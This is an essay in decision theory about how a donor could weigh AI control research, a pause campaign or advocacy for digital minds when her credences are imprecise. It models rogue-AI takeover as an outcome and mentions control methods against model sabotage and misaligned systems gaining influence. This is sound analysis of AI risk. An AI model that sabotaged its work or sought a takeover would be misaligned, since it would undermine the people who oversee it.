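| 2 | −0.005 | 0.0100 | −0.0100 | 0.005 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | −0.0200 | 0.005 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 3 | −0.002 | 0.0020 | 0.0000 | 0.000 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.0010 |
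| 3 | −0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 0.000 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.0003 |

The first pair of rows concerns outcome robustness. In both, the research lowers the probability of R by two percentage points, as its supporters want. In the first row, this removes 0.020 × 0.7 = 0.014 of value from R, while B gains 0.010 × 2.0 = 0.020. M loses 0.0002 and O contributes nothing, so the total is +0.0058. In the second row, V(B) is 0.2 instead of 2.0, so B gains only 0.002 and the total is −0.0122.

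DiGiovanni doesn't calculate where the sign changes, but it follows from his figures. With everything else in the first pair fixed, the result is

0.01 × V(B) − 0.0142,

which is zero when V(B) is 1.42. That is about twice the value of R. The reason is that only half of the probability taken from R goes to B, and most of the rest goes to O, which is worth 0 in these rows. So a person could be certain that benevolent humans would do better than rogue AI, value the two at 1.2 and 0.7, and still have to conclude that the research does harm. DiGiovanni introduces the pair with the question of whether B is better or worse than R, but in his own figures that question doesn't settle the sign.

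In the second pair, the research makes R half a point less likely in one row and half a point more likely in the other. If Δp(B) and Δp(M) stay fixed and O absorbs the difference, the result is −0.002 − 0.5 × Δp(R), which changes sign when Δp(R) is −0.004 rather than at zero. If the research makes a takeover (R) 0.3 points less likely, it still does harm, because it also takes 1.2 points from O, which is worth 0.5 here, and moves a third of the combined 1.5 points to M.

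The third pair of rows is about side effects. R becomes 0.2 points less likely in both rows. In the first row, B gains all 0.2 points. In the second, B gains 0.04 and O gains the other 0.16. The research breaks even when B gains 0.075 of the 0.2 points. A researcher could be right about how many takeovers her work prevents, and that B is better than R, and still do harm because preventing R usually leads to O rather than B.

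Even good information about where the probability goes may not be enough. Suppose an intervention moves 10 percentage points from R to B and 1 point from R to M, and that B is better than R, which is better than M. This looks like an excellent trade. The change in expected value is

0.10 × (V(B) − V(R)) + 0.01 × (V(M) − V(R)).

Now suppose that V(B) is 0.75, V(R) is 0.70 and V(M) is −0.5, all within DiGiovanni's ranges. The first term is 0.005 and the second is −0.012, so the intervention's net value is −0.007. If V(B) is 2 instead, the net value is 0.118. The intervention is good only if the gap between B and R is more than a tenth of the gap between R and M. An agent who knows the order of the three outcomes may still have no idea whether this condition holds.

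A strategy can have side effects and still pass these tests. DiGiovanni notes that it would be enough to have reason to think the side effects are good overall, or smaller than the intended benefit.

### Allowing every combination

The three pairs are only six of the combinations that the ranges permit. If every combination is allowed, the total runs from about −0.085 to +0.092. (This interval isn't in DiGiovanni's post but follows from his ranges.)

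Both ends of the range are odd. At the top, the probabilities of B, O and R rise as far as their ranges permit. The total increase of 4.6 percentage points comes entirely from M, which is worth −0.5. So control research achieves its best result when it makes a takeover by rogue AI one point more likely. At the bottom, the research lowers the probability of R by the full two points, and that probability shifts to a future controlled by malevolent humans.

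Few people would defend either of these combinations. They are possible because DiGiovanni guesses at R, B and O and leaves M as the remainder, which lets M change by up to 4.6 points in either direction. He gives no argument that control research could affect M that much, and in his six rows M never changes by more than half a point. If Δp(M) must stay within half a point of zero and the other ranges stay the same, the interval shrinks to about −0.037 to +0.045, less than half its previous width.

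Some combinations of values might also be implausible. DiGiovanni lets the values of the four outcomes vary independently, which he describes as a simplifying assumption. But whatever makes one outcome good may make another good too. If reflection reliably leads intelligent beings to better values, for example, B and R would probably both be near the top of their ranges, and the agent could drop the combinations in which only one is. She would have to argue for each such restriction, but each would narrow the interval without giving her a single number. If she restricts only M, she still can't tell whether the research does good or harm.

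### Whether the ranges are too wide

Greaves and MacAskill don't think any plausible degree of imprecision undermines the case for work on AI risk. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they claim that no reasonable set of distributions includes one on which such work saves only 0.001 lives per $100 (one life per $100,000). They presumably mean to exclude anything worse as well. DiGiovanni replies that this greatly understates how such work might backfire.

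The size of the future can't settle the disagreement. If a trillion people might live in it, $100 that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves one life in expectation, which is a thousand times the figure that Greaves and MacAskill consider too low. But $100 that raises the risk by the same amount loses one life in expectation. A larger future increases the possible harm as much as the possible benefit, so Greaves and MacAskill still need a reason to rule out that the money raises the risk.

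A change of a percentage point or two in the probability of a takeover may also seem too large for one research project, and it certainly is for the donor's grant. But dividing all four changes in probability by a million only divides the result by a million and doesn't change its sign. The sign depends on how large the side effects are relative to the intended effect, so the first pair still breaks even when V(B) is 1.42.

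Many people doubt the argument at this step. In a comment on DiGiovanni's 2026 summary of it, Elias Schmied said he remained sceptical that the suggested dangers of promoting wisdom, cooperation and altruism could outweigh the intuitive benefits, and that this was probably his main disagreement. The same doubt applies to AI control, because its intended effect is easy to explain and each way it could backfire takes longer to explain.

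DiGiovanni's model shows what a sceptic of this kind would have to defend. Suppose she is confident that control research takes probability only from R, and that at least nine tenths of it goes to B. In the worst case the remaining tenth goes to M, at −0.5. The research is then good whenever

0.9 × V(B) − 0.05 > V(R).

V(R) is at most 1, so a value of at least 1.2 for B would be enough, whatever the exact figures are. That position isn't outlandish, but it combines a claim about side effects with a claim about how much better humans would be than the AI systems that might replace them. A feeling that the dangers are far-fetched supports at most the claim about side effects.

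A sceptic might also suspect that DiGiovanni chose ranges that were bound to give a mixed result. He lets Δp(R) be positive or negative and lets V(B) fall below V(R), so the total can have either sign. The calculation shows only what follows from these ranges. To judge whether they are right, one has to look at the reasons for each of them.

The reasons vary in quality. One can easily see how control research might make companies complacent, and most people can imagine that humans might manage the universe badly if they controlled it. The range for O has much weaker support, because it covers everything from a war between great powers to civilisations that nobody has observed. Still, the mixed result doesn't depend on any single range. The first and third pairs don't require the research to make takeovers more likely, and the second and third don't require B to be worse than R.

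### Finer categories

Four outcomes may be too few. DiGiovanni considers the suggestion of dividing the future into many precise categories that together cover everything, such as "alignment succeeds, several AI systems develop at similar speeds, and locking in values is technically easy". If the categories were fine enough, each would have a fairly definite value, and no catch-all would be needed.

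However, the number of categories doubles with each feature that can be present or absent, so ten features give 1,024 categories and twenty give more than a million. The agent needs a value for each category and a probability for it under each strategy, so in practice she can consider only a few features. Some features are also unclear, since AI safety researchers are still trying to clarify what "alignment" means.

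Describing a future by a handful of features may leave open whether a strategy would do more good than harm in it. DiGiovanni's example is advocacy for the welfare of digital minds, one of the donor's four courses. Suppose that it is hard to tell whether an AI system can have good or bad experiences, that most people want humans to keep tight control over AI systems but would change their minds if they saw the systems as persons, and that misaligned systems tend to cooperate more with people who treat them well. This describes a much more specific future than "no takeover" does. In some versions of it, the advocacy prevents moral atrocities against AI systems and helps them cooperate with humans, while in others it mainly weakens the measures that keep dangerous systems under control. We can't tell from the description which effect is larger, so the category has a catch-all of its own.

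Splitting a category does help if the agent knows something about the parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she divides R into takeovers by cooperative AI systems, worth 0.6 to 1, and takeovers by hostile ones, worth 0 to 0.5. If she knows only that between 20% and 80% of takeovers would be by cooperative systems, the value of R runs from 0.12 to 0.9, which is only slightly narrower than the original 0 to 1. If she has good reason to put the share at exactly half, it runs from 0.3 to 0.75. The split is therefore useful to the extent that she can weight the parts, which was her original difficulty.

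A better reason for finer categories is that a strategy may affect some parts of a category more than others. DiGiovanni's model excludes this, because the research can't change the value of an outcome. But control methods might mainly stop hostile systems, or mainly clumsy ones, and then the takeovers they prevent wouldn't be typical. In the first pair, suppose the prevented takeovers are worth 0.1 on average instead of 0.7. The research then breaks even when V(B) is 0.22, so it does good over almost the whole range for B. If the prevented takeovers are worth 1, it breaks even at 2.02 and does harm over the whole range. A more detailed model could therefore settle whether the research does good or harm, provided the agent found out which takeovers the research prevents.

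DiGiovanni says he would welcome an argument that a finer model allows strategies to be compared. He expects none of the existing arguments to succeed, but he hasn't shown that none could. No one has shown how fine the categories would have to be.

### Evidence that could narrow each range

Δp(R) is probably the easiest to study. Researchers can test whether control methods stop a model from sabotaging its work. They can also check whether companies that adopt the methods release more dangerous systems than they otherwise would, and ask people who join the field what they would have done instead. None of this would show the effect on a permanent takeover, but if companies with control measures turned out to be more cautious in general, one of the main reasons for allowing a positive Δp(R) would be weaker.

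To narrow the ranges for Δp(B) and Δp(M), the donor would have to know who would control powerful AI if the AI systems didn't. That depends partly on laws, the structure of AI companies and whether anyone could use obedient systems to seize power, all of which people can investigate now. It would be better for her to estimate Δp(M) directly than to calculate it from the other changes. Evidence about Δp(O) might come from earlier arms races and from watching whether governments treat better control as a reason to build AI faster. Such studies wouldn't cover the part of O that nobody has thought of.

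The values are harder to estimate. Some of the imprecision in V(R) comes from factual uncertainty about what AI systems would do after a takeover, and experiments on how present systems treat others may provide weak evidence about that. History provides some evidence about how people behave when they gain lasting power, which bears on V(B) and V(M). V(O) depends partly on whether there are alien civilisations that could settle the same regions of space, and on what they are like. But even if the donor knew exactly what would happen, part of each range would remain, because she would still have to decide how good the outcome was. She would need moral argument to do that, and further studies of AI systems won't replace it.

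The break-even points can help her decide which of these to look into. In the first pair, a perfect study confirming that control research lowers the probability of R by two points would leave the sign uncertain. A convincing argument that V(B) is above 1.5 would establish the sign, if the other figures in that pair were right.

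## Comparing strategies whose ranges overlap

Once the donor has a range of values for each strategy, she will often find that the ranges overlap. That doesn't always prevent a comparison, as she found with the research grant. Suppose she puts the probability *p* that a pause in AI development would help anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65, and that supporting a pause gains 1 if it would help and loses 1 if it wouldn't. (These values, and later numbers about her, are invented.) Supporting it then has an expected value of

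*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1,

which runs from −0.1 to 0.3. A second version of the campaign would also give schools a guide to AI, worth 0.05 whether or not a pause helps. Its range is −0.05 to 0.35. The two ranges overlap almost completely, but the second version is ahead by 0.05 at every value of *p*, so she should prefer it.

Comparing support with opposition is harder. *A note against the maximality rule*, a short 2026 essay about someone who can support a pause, oppose it or do neither, gives *p* a range of 0.45 to 0.65. If opposing a pause has the reverse payoffs, its expected value is 1 − 2*p*, which runs from −0.3 to 0.1. The expected value of supporting a pause minus that of opposing it is then 4*p* − 2, which runs from −0.2 to 0.6. Supporting is better only if *p* is above 0.5, and the donor can't say whether it is.

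### Incomparable options and equally good ones

The two campaigns aren't equally good, because a small improvement to one wouldn't make it better than the other. If two options are exactly equal, any improvement to one, however small, makes it better. Someone choosing between two identical cans of soup, for example, should take the one that costs a penny less. But someone torn between becoming a nurse and becoming a carpenter probably wouldn't settle the matter on learning that nurses earn £10 a year more than she thought. The two careers are incomparable for her, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

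The guide for schools is such a test for the donor. With the guide, supporting a pause is anywhere from 0.15 worse to 0.65 better than opposing it, so she still can't say which is better. If her credence that a pause would help were exactly 0.5, the two campaigns would be equal without the guide, and adding it would break the tie.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses a formal version of this test. Someone has a "preferential gap" between two options if she may choose either, and some improvement to one of them would still leave her free to choose either. The article is about designing AI agents with such gaps so that they don't mind when humans shut them down.

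### What different rules recommend

The donor still has to choose, and several rules tell her how to use the whole range. They disagree about the pause.

| Option | Expected value | Lowest | Highest | Midpoint | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support a pause | 2*p* − 1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Oppose a pause | 1 − 2*p* | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

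DiGiovanni uses maximality, which permits any option that no other option beats under every distribution. Here it permits all three. At 0.65, supporting a pause is best, doing nothing is second and opposing a pause is worst, and at 0.45 that order is reversed.

Maximality is attractive because any rule that ranked more options would favour one over another even though some distribution that the donor accepts favours the reverse. But *A note against the maximality rule* compares the search for a dissenting distribution to motivated reasoning, since one only has to find a plausible case against each option and can ignore how likely the cases are. A range from 0.45 to 0.65 seems to lean towards a pause, and maximality ignores this. The essay overstates the point when it adds that the result is the same as for someone with exactly even odds, because that person would let the guide for schools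 break the tie. It also suggests restating the rule as a principle of caution, on which one chooses an option only if its worst plausible case beats the best plausible case for every alternative. That would be a different and much stricter rule, which wouldn't even favour the campaign with the guide over the one without, because the worst case with the guide (−0.05) is below the best case without it (0.3).

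The worst-case rule selects the option with the highest minimum, so the donor does nothing. This suits someone who badly wants to avoid doing harm. The rule also does better than maximality on Elga's pair of bets, which together guarantee a gain. Mogensen (2019) points out in *Maximal cluelessness* that a person who follows the worst-case rule and thinks ahead will accept the first bet, because she knows she will then accept the second. Maximality lets her decline both. But the worst-case rule requires the donor to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct, so she would have to do nothing even if the value of supporting a pause ranged from −0.001 to 100. In some cases, the rule would even require her to pay to avoid free information.

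Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one. If the donor supports a pause, her regret is largest when *p* is 0.45, where she gets −0.1 but would have got 0.1 by opposing it, a regret of 0.2. Her maximum regret is 0.6 if she opposes a pause and 0.3 if she does nothing, so she supports it. Unlike the worst-case rule, this one always compares options under the same distribution, and it reflects how much is at stake.

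However, regret depends on which options she has thought of. Suppose she discovers that she could pay for a campaign five times as large against a pause, worth 0.5 at the lower value of *p* and −1.5 at the upper one. Its largest regret is 1.8, so she won't choose it. But with this option added, the largest regret is 0.6 for supporting a pause and 0.5 for doing nothing, so by this rule she should now do nothing. It seems odd that an option she rejects should change her choice between the other two, especially since she suspects there are more options she hasn't thought of.

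Comparing midpoints also favours support, whose midpoint is 0.1, compared with 0 for doing nothing and −0.1 for opposition. A midpoint favours neither end of the range, and adding new options to the comparison doesn't change it. But it depends only on the two endpoints, and the donor has no better reason to weight them equally than to weight them in some other way.

### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice that many people consider easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation saved a young child's life for about $4,500. Saving a life is better than granting a wish if everything else is equal, but Mogensen argues that we have little idea whether it is.

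Saving children's lives may or may not increase the population, because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Studies differ on which effect is larger. A bigger population might produce more inventions or further strain the environment, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Even a tiny change could matter more than the lives saved directly. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If the donor's set of probability distributions includes even one on which the nets slightly raise the risk, maximality doesn't favour the nets.

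Mogensen isn't recommending Make-A-Wish, and he admits he can't prove that a rational person's set must be so wide. He relies on the intuition that our evidence is too ambiguous for anything narrower. He also finds faults in maximality, but he knows of no rule that is better overall, so he thinks we shouldn't draw conclusions that conflict with it.

Besides maximality, Mogensen considers what he calls the liberal rule, which permits only options that are at least as good as every other under some distribution. With just two charities to choose from, this rule leads to the same conclusion. It permits Make-A-Wish, which is the better of the two under one distribution. When there are three options, the two rules can disagree about which are permitted.

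### An option that is best under no distribution

Suppose that doing nothing about the pause is worth −0.01, because the donor would lose a small deposit. Maximality still permits it, since it beats supporting a pause when *p* is 0.45 and opposing one when *p* is 0.65. But it is never the best of the three, because supporting a pause is better whenever *p* is at least 0.5 and opposing one is better whenever *p* is at most 0.5.

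In an entry to the 2026 competition on DiGiovanni's argument, the philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a case of this kind to challenge the conclusion that impartial altruists have no reason to prefer any action to another. The donor could toss a fair coin, support a pause if it lands heads and oppose one if it lands tails. The expected value of this plan is

0.5 × (2*p* − 1) + 0.5 × (1 − 2*p*) = 0,

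whatever *p* is. It beats doing nothing under every distribution, so by DiGiovanni's own standard the donor should prefer it. In Thornley's version, one option saves 100 lives if some claim is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. The person is so clueless that her credence in the claim runs from below 0.01 to above 0.99. A coin toss between the first two saves 50 lives in expectation under every distribution, which makes choosing the single life hard to defend.

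More generally, under standard mathematical assumptions, if an option is not best under any distribution, some lottery over the other options beats it. Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose such an option, and that it is permissible to choose one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution. He doesn't recommend the lottery, because a lottery is never uniquely best. He suggests asking what probability one would give if forced to name a number, and then using it to maximise expected value. If the donor's number is 0.55, she supports the pause.

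In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz reaches a related view by a different argument. He follows the philosopher Sarah Moss, who thinks that someone with imprecise credences should act by identifying with one exact credence, and so needs no special decision rule.

Thornley's rule is of limited help with the pause, because it excludes doing nothing but permits both supporting and opposing a pause, the two options that could do the most harm. Clifton, a judge in the competition, doubts that being best under one distribution should count for much. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best option under one distribution but terrible under another, where the best option is leaving to campaign for a pause. If common-sense morality favours a third course that is not best under any distribution, Clifton thinks that course should at least be permissible.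 Thornley agrees that it might be, once other moral views are taken into account, but still considers it the wrong choice on impartial grounds alone.

Clifton also questions whether anyone can tell which options are never best. Thornley proposes comparing an option with its close neighbours. Reflection alone could hardly lead someone to think that giving exactly $5 to a charity is better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01, so he infers that giving $5 is never best. Clifton objects that real choices vary in many ways, so the same test might exclude every option. Thornley replies that some extreme options, such as giving away all one's money, have neighbours on only one side. Another participant noticed that if a cent makes no difference, $5 is neither better nor worse than its neighbours and could still be among the best. The test therefore works only if there is some reason to think that one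 of the neighbours is better.

Clifton's other doubt is that once the coin lands, the donor has to carry out one of the two campaigns, and she doesn't prefer either to doing nothing. So she prefers the plan while knowing that this preference will disappear before she acts on it. Thornley answers that randomising can sometimes be better than each of its results, for instance when it is the fairest way to decide which of two people receives a benefit. That seems true, but fairness isn't the reason to prefer the lottery in the pause case.

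Pedro Afonso's *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness* (2026) raises another problem for rules that use randomisation. Suppose one of two buttons prevents a disaster, and it is certainly A under one distribution and certainly B under the other. If only consequences matter and the labels don't, a rule that always selects a single way of choosing must select a fair coin toss, which has a 50% chance of preventing the disaster under both distributions. Afonso also assumes that rational agents keep their own way of choosing when offered someone else's. So the agent prefers the coin toss to the method of someone who presses A with probability 75%, which has a 75% chance of success under the first distribution and 25% under the second.

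Now suppose the buttons have only a 50% chance of working. If they don't work, someone else prevents the disaster under the first distribution and nobody does under the second. The agent's own method now has chances of 75% and 25%, while a rival who always presses B has 50% and 50%. These are the same two prospects as before, but to keep her own method she would have to choose the one she previously rejected. So no rule can meet all of Afonso's conditions. Maximality avoids the contradiction by permitting both prospects instead of selecting one.

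### Preferring one option to a degree

Magnus Vinding, another entrant, thinks the mistake is to ask for an all-or-nothing verdict. Suppose a group of people will be tortured for life unless the donor acts, and her action might do anything from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under maximality, she may do nothing. If a trivial piece of evidence then rules out the extra nanosecond, she must act. Vinding finds it implausible that such weak evidence should be decisive when much stronger evidence for acting had no effect on the verdict.

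He proposes that preference should come in degrees. If one option beats another under every distribution, the donor prefers it fully. Otherwise her degree of preference for A over B is

(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range).

In the original pause case, supporting a pause has a midpoint of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.2, and doing nothing has 0 for both. The degree of preference for support over doing nothing is therefore 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. Opposition has a midpoint of −0.1 and a half-width of 0.2, so the degree of preference for support over opposition is (0.1 − (−0.1)) / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. Vinding offers this formula as an example of a graded approach that is already more plausible than maximality, but he doesn't claim that it is the best one.

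The formula also gives some weight to direct benefits when the long-run effects are unclear. If the bed nets do 1 unit of direct good and their other effects could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, the degree of preference for giving over doing nothing is 1/1,000. That is a weak reason to give, and a small asymmetry in the range of other effects can reverse it. If that range were −1,003 to 1,000, the degree would be slightly negative.

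DiGiovanni has a similar worry about vague boundaries. When he tries to weigh all the consequences of two strategies, he sees no reason to think the upper end of the range is further from zero than the lower end, or closer to it. In the pause case, suppose the lower end of the range for *p* could reasonably be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.48 and the upper end anywhere from 0.55 to 0.68. The degree of preference for support over doing nothing then runs from about −0.33 to 0.8, so the donor can't tell which option she prefers. Vinding replies that she will face this problem in fewer cases than under maximality, and that the best-supported strategies have stronger arguments for them than against them. He is probably right about the first point. DiGiovanni disputes the second, and a graded formula can't establish it.

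The judges also questioned what a degree of preference means, since whether to prefer A to B looks like a yes-or-no question. They further objected that Vinding's formula violates the independence axiom, which requires that adding the same consequences to both options not change their ranking. Vinding himself gave an example with four distributions, in which the added consequences are worth −1 under the first two and 1 under the last two.

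| Option | Under 1 | Under 2 | Under 3 | Under 4 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with the addition | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with the addition | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The addition moves B ahead of A, although it doesn't change the difference between them under any of the distributions. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, because the addition changes the range of total value the donor might expect from each option. But it is a serious problem for an impartial altruist, because most of the universe is beyond her influence and her ranking of two grants could then depend on how good she thinks distant galaxies are.

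One judge would instead try the midpoint of the differences between two options. The addition then has no effect, but the preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three options are worth (3, 3, −4), (−2, 5, −2) and (0, 0, 0) under three distributions. This rule prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

### Money pumps

Circular preferences are a classic target of money pumps, and a similar argument applies to incomparability. In a 2022 book on money pumps, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends this kind of argument for complete preferences. In the pause case it works like this:

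1. The donor has arranged to support a pause and provide the guide for schools.
2. Someone offers to let her oppose a pause instead. She has no preference between these two, so she may accept.
3. He then offers to let her support a pause without the guide. She has no preference between this and opposing a pause, so she may accept again.
4. She now has her original campaign without the guide, which is worse by 0.05 under every distribution.

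She would presumably pay to get the guide back, and then he could start again. This couldn't happen if she ranked every pair of options consistently. If opposing a pause were at least as good as the full campaign, and the campaign without the guide were at least as good as opposing a pause, losing the guide couldn't make her worse off.

Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that she may accept each offer but doesn't have to. She can remember that she gave up the full campaign and refuse anything worse than it. Gustafsson's argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still open. On that assumption, a donor who had the full campaign and a donor who never did should treat the final offer alike, since both can now either oppose a pause or support one without the guide. But the first donor can see that accepting would complete a series of trades she would have refused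 as a package. Relying on that memory seems sensible, at least until new evidence gives her a reason to choose differently.

Someone who forgets her past choices or doesn't plan can still lose money this way. A donor who switches between campaigns whenever her mood changes will pay to close one office and open another, though maximality permits each choice. But even if the money pump argument succeeded, it would show only that she should rank supporting and opposing a pause, and either ranking would prevent these losses.

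### What a better-informed self would prefer

Caspar Hare (2010) raised a different puzzle, which we can adapt to the two campaigns. One of two sealed envelopes commits the donor's money to supporting a pause and the other to opposing one, and a fair coin decides which is which. Someone then adds the guide for schools to the left envelope. Each envelope is equally likely to contain either campaign, and the left one also contains the guide, which is good, so it seems obvious that she should take the left one. She should also take it under maximality, because it is better by 0.05 under every distribution.

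If she looked inside before choosing, she would have no preference, whatever she found. The left envelope's advantage over the other would range from −0.15 to 0.65 if it contained support and the guide, and from −0.55 to 0.25 if it contained opposition and the guide. So taking the left envelope without looking conflicts with a plausible principle of deference, that she shouldn't prefer one option if she is certain that a better-informed self wouldn't. Someone with an exact credence of 0.55 doesn't face this conflict. She would prefer the left envelope for its guide until she looked, and then whichever envelope contained support for a pause.

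Hare concludes that one should take the improved option. On that view, the principle of deference needs an exception. One argument for making it is that the better-informed self has no ranking of the envelopes, which is different from judging them equally good, and it isn't clear that one should defer to the lack of a ranking.

Clifton suggested enlarging the set of distributions to keep the principle. The donor would add one on which *p* is 0.45 if the left envelope supports a pause and 0.65 if it opposes one. The left envelope is worse on that distribution, so she has no preference before she looks either. The same method would stop Thornley's coin toss from beating doing nothing, but it requires adding a distribution on which the coin is connected to whether a pause would help, and the donor knows that it isn't. Clifton answers that the added distributions would represent how she chooses,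 not what she believes. Thornley worries that it is then unclear why they should affect what she may do.

In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) states a related principle for lotteries, negative dominance, under which one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Thornley's coin toss violates the corresponding principle for strategies, because the toss is better than doing nothing but neither campaign is. Lederman proves that negative dominance conflicts with the independence axiom for lotteries when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes.

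Christian Tarsney, Lederman and Dean Spears (2025) use negative dominance in an argument against incomparability in ethics. A constructed case shows how it works. Suppose that life as a nurse and life as a carpenter are incomparable, and remain so if either gets slightly better. There are two ways to settle the careers of Ann and Ben with a coin:

- In the first lottery, both become nurses or both become carpenters.
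- In the second, one becomes a nurse and the other a carpenter, and both have slightly better lives of that kind.

Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but the second offers a better version of each career. The second lottery therefore gives everyone better prospects, so it is better by a weak version of the Pareto principle. But whichever outcomes of the two lotteries we compare, one person is slightly better off under the second, while the other has a life that is incomparable with the one they would have had under the first. If that makes the outcomes as a whole incomparable, no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, and negative dominance implies that the second lottery isn't better. One way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that the two lives are incomparable.

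A supporter of maximality would give up negative dominance instead. If the two careers are incomparable because there are several acceptable ways of valuing them, the second lottery has a higher expected value under every one of those valuations, so she would consider it better. She might then pay for the second lottery while knowing that she won't consider its result better than either result of the first. This seems uncomfortable, but less so than insisting that either one career is better or the two are exactly equal.

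DiGiovanni's more general reply is that arguments from deference and reflection concern what a set of preferences should look like, and aren't evidence about the expected consequences of the donor supporting or opposing a pause. This is a good answer to anyone who uses these arguments to justify a particular strategy, but it doesn't remove the conflict between the principles.

Another entry to the competition describes a kind of deference that his reply doesn't cover. Suppose a researcher shares the donor's aims, has examined evidence the donor can't see, and reports that supporting a pause has better expected consequences. If the donor has good reason to trust the researcher on this question, the report is evidence about the consequences themselves, just as a doctor's advice is evidence about a treatment. Such a researcher is hard to find, though, since nobody has a track record on long-run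 effects.

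## Estimating the effect of possibilities not yet thought of

The donor's comparison between funding research and doing nothing depended on *r* − *n*, the value of the catch-all if she funds the research minus its value if she does nothing. She kept a range for this difference because she saw no good reason to pick a single number. In the fourth post of his sequence, DiGiovanni reviews several proposed methods that might supply a number, or at least a sign, and rejects them all. He notes, though, that some of the people who proposed them weren't trying to solve the problem of unawareness.

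### How hypotheses come to mind

Someone choosing a strategy might be able to infer something about the considerations she doesn't know from the ones she does, but that depends on how she came across them. DiGiovanni points out that people tend to think of hypotheses that interest them, or that come up in their reading and conversations. Communities also repeat what their early members happened to say. Nobody has evidence about distant parts of the universe.

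Suppose the donor's discussion group has found 12 considerations in favour of technical research and 8 against, all equally important. If the group notices both kinds equally easily, about 60% of all considerations favour the research. But most members may work in the field and want it to succeed. If that makes them twice as likely to notice a favourable consideration, the ratio among all considerations is 6 to 8, and only 43% are favourable. Or perhaps members earn more admiration for a clever objection, and are twice as likely to notice an unfavourable consideration. Then the ratio is 12 to 4, and 75% are favourable. Both tendencies are plausible, and the donor can't measure either, because nobody has a list of the undiscovered considerations.

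A modest correction for this bias could change the donor's choice. A similar bias does little harm in a choice about lunch, because no reasonable correction would change the result.

### Assuming that unknown effects cancel out

The easiest solution is to set *r* equal to *n*. MacAskill does something like this for the way our actions change who is born over thousands of years. In a remark DiGiovanni quotes, he says the chance of harm "cancels out against the chance of actually doing even more good". Soares treats surprises in forecasting similarly. If he has no idea what they will be, and no reason to think they will make an event more or less likely, he expects his credence to change more in future but leaves it unchanged for now.

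This works well for what Greaves calls simple cluelessness, such as when a company chooses whether to run a safety test on Tuesday or Wednesday.

DiGiovanni objects that people do have information about the catch-all, and that this information changes whenever they discover something. Suppose the donor is considering funding advocacy for the welfare of digital minds, and assumes the unknown effects are equally good whether or not she does. Then she learns that the advocacy might help misaligned AI systems take over, by making people sympathetic to them. She has to count this danger, but she also has to reconsider what else she may have missed. There might be more dangers like it, or it might have been the worst one left, in which case the remaining unknowns are better than she thought. It would be a coincidence if these two reasons for revising her estimate of the unknowns were exactly equal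 in strength.

Suppose an urn holds ten balls, each representing an undiscovered consideration of equal weight. A ball is black if the consideration counts against the advocacy and white if it favours it. The donor draws one at random, and it is black.

- If she knew that the urn held five of each colour, four of the remaining nine are black, so the next ball has a 44% chance of being black.
- If a separate toss of a fair coin determined each ball's colour, her draw says nothing about the others, and the chance is still 50%.
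- If the urn was equally likely to hold eight black and two white balls or the reverse, her draw makes the mostly black urn four times as likely as the other. The chance is then 0.8 × 7/9 + 0.2 × 1/9, or about 64%.

All three cases start out perfectly symmetric, but only the coin-toss case stays that way, because its considerations are unrelated to each other. The effects of a single campaign on a single society seem likely to be related. So DiGiovanni is right that she can't keep assuming exact cancellation after every discovery. She is also past the starting point, since she has already discovered several considerations.

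But this shows only that the symmetry isn't exact, and an approximate symmetry may be good enough. With a credence of 0.2 in the catch-all and a known advantage of 1 for the research, the research stayed ahead unless *n* exceeded *r* by more than 4. To show that the method fails, DiGiovanni must also show that the imbalance among unknown effects could be large compared with the known advantage. That is plausible for effects on the whole future, but it doesn't follow just because a discovery disturbs the balance.

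Robi Rahman drew the opposite conclusion from the same argument. He commented that if we discover which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them in that direction and act on the result, so we aren't clueless. DiGiovanni replied that the information supports corrections in several directions and that the overall correction is ambiguous. In the urn model, Rahman would be right if the donor knew how the urn was filled. If she doesn't know, her answer could be anywhere from 44% to 64%, so she can't say which colour is more likely.

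In AI safety, cancellation is most useful for choosing between similar projects. Suppose two teams test the same company's models for sabotage, at the same cost and with the same methods, but one reports its results a month sooner. The two teams' tests probably have about the same effect on public trust and on the race between companies. The donor therefore has a reason to treat their unknown effects as equal, a reason she lacks when she compares research with a pause campaign.

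### Treating known considerations as a sample

Another method is to extrapolate from the considerations she knows. This doesn't require them to be a perfectly fair sample. Let *d* be the known advantage of one strategy over another, and suppose the unknown considerations add *b* × *d* on average. The expected total is then

(1 + *b*) × *d*,

which has the same sign as *d* whenever *b* is greater than −1. Unknown considerations could therefore tend to point the other way, and cancel most of the known advantage, without reversing the choice.

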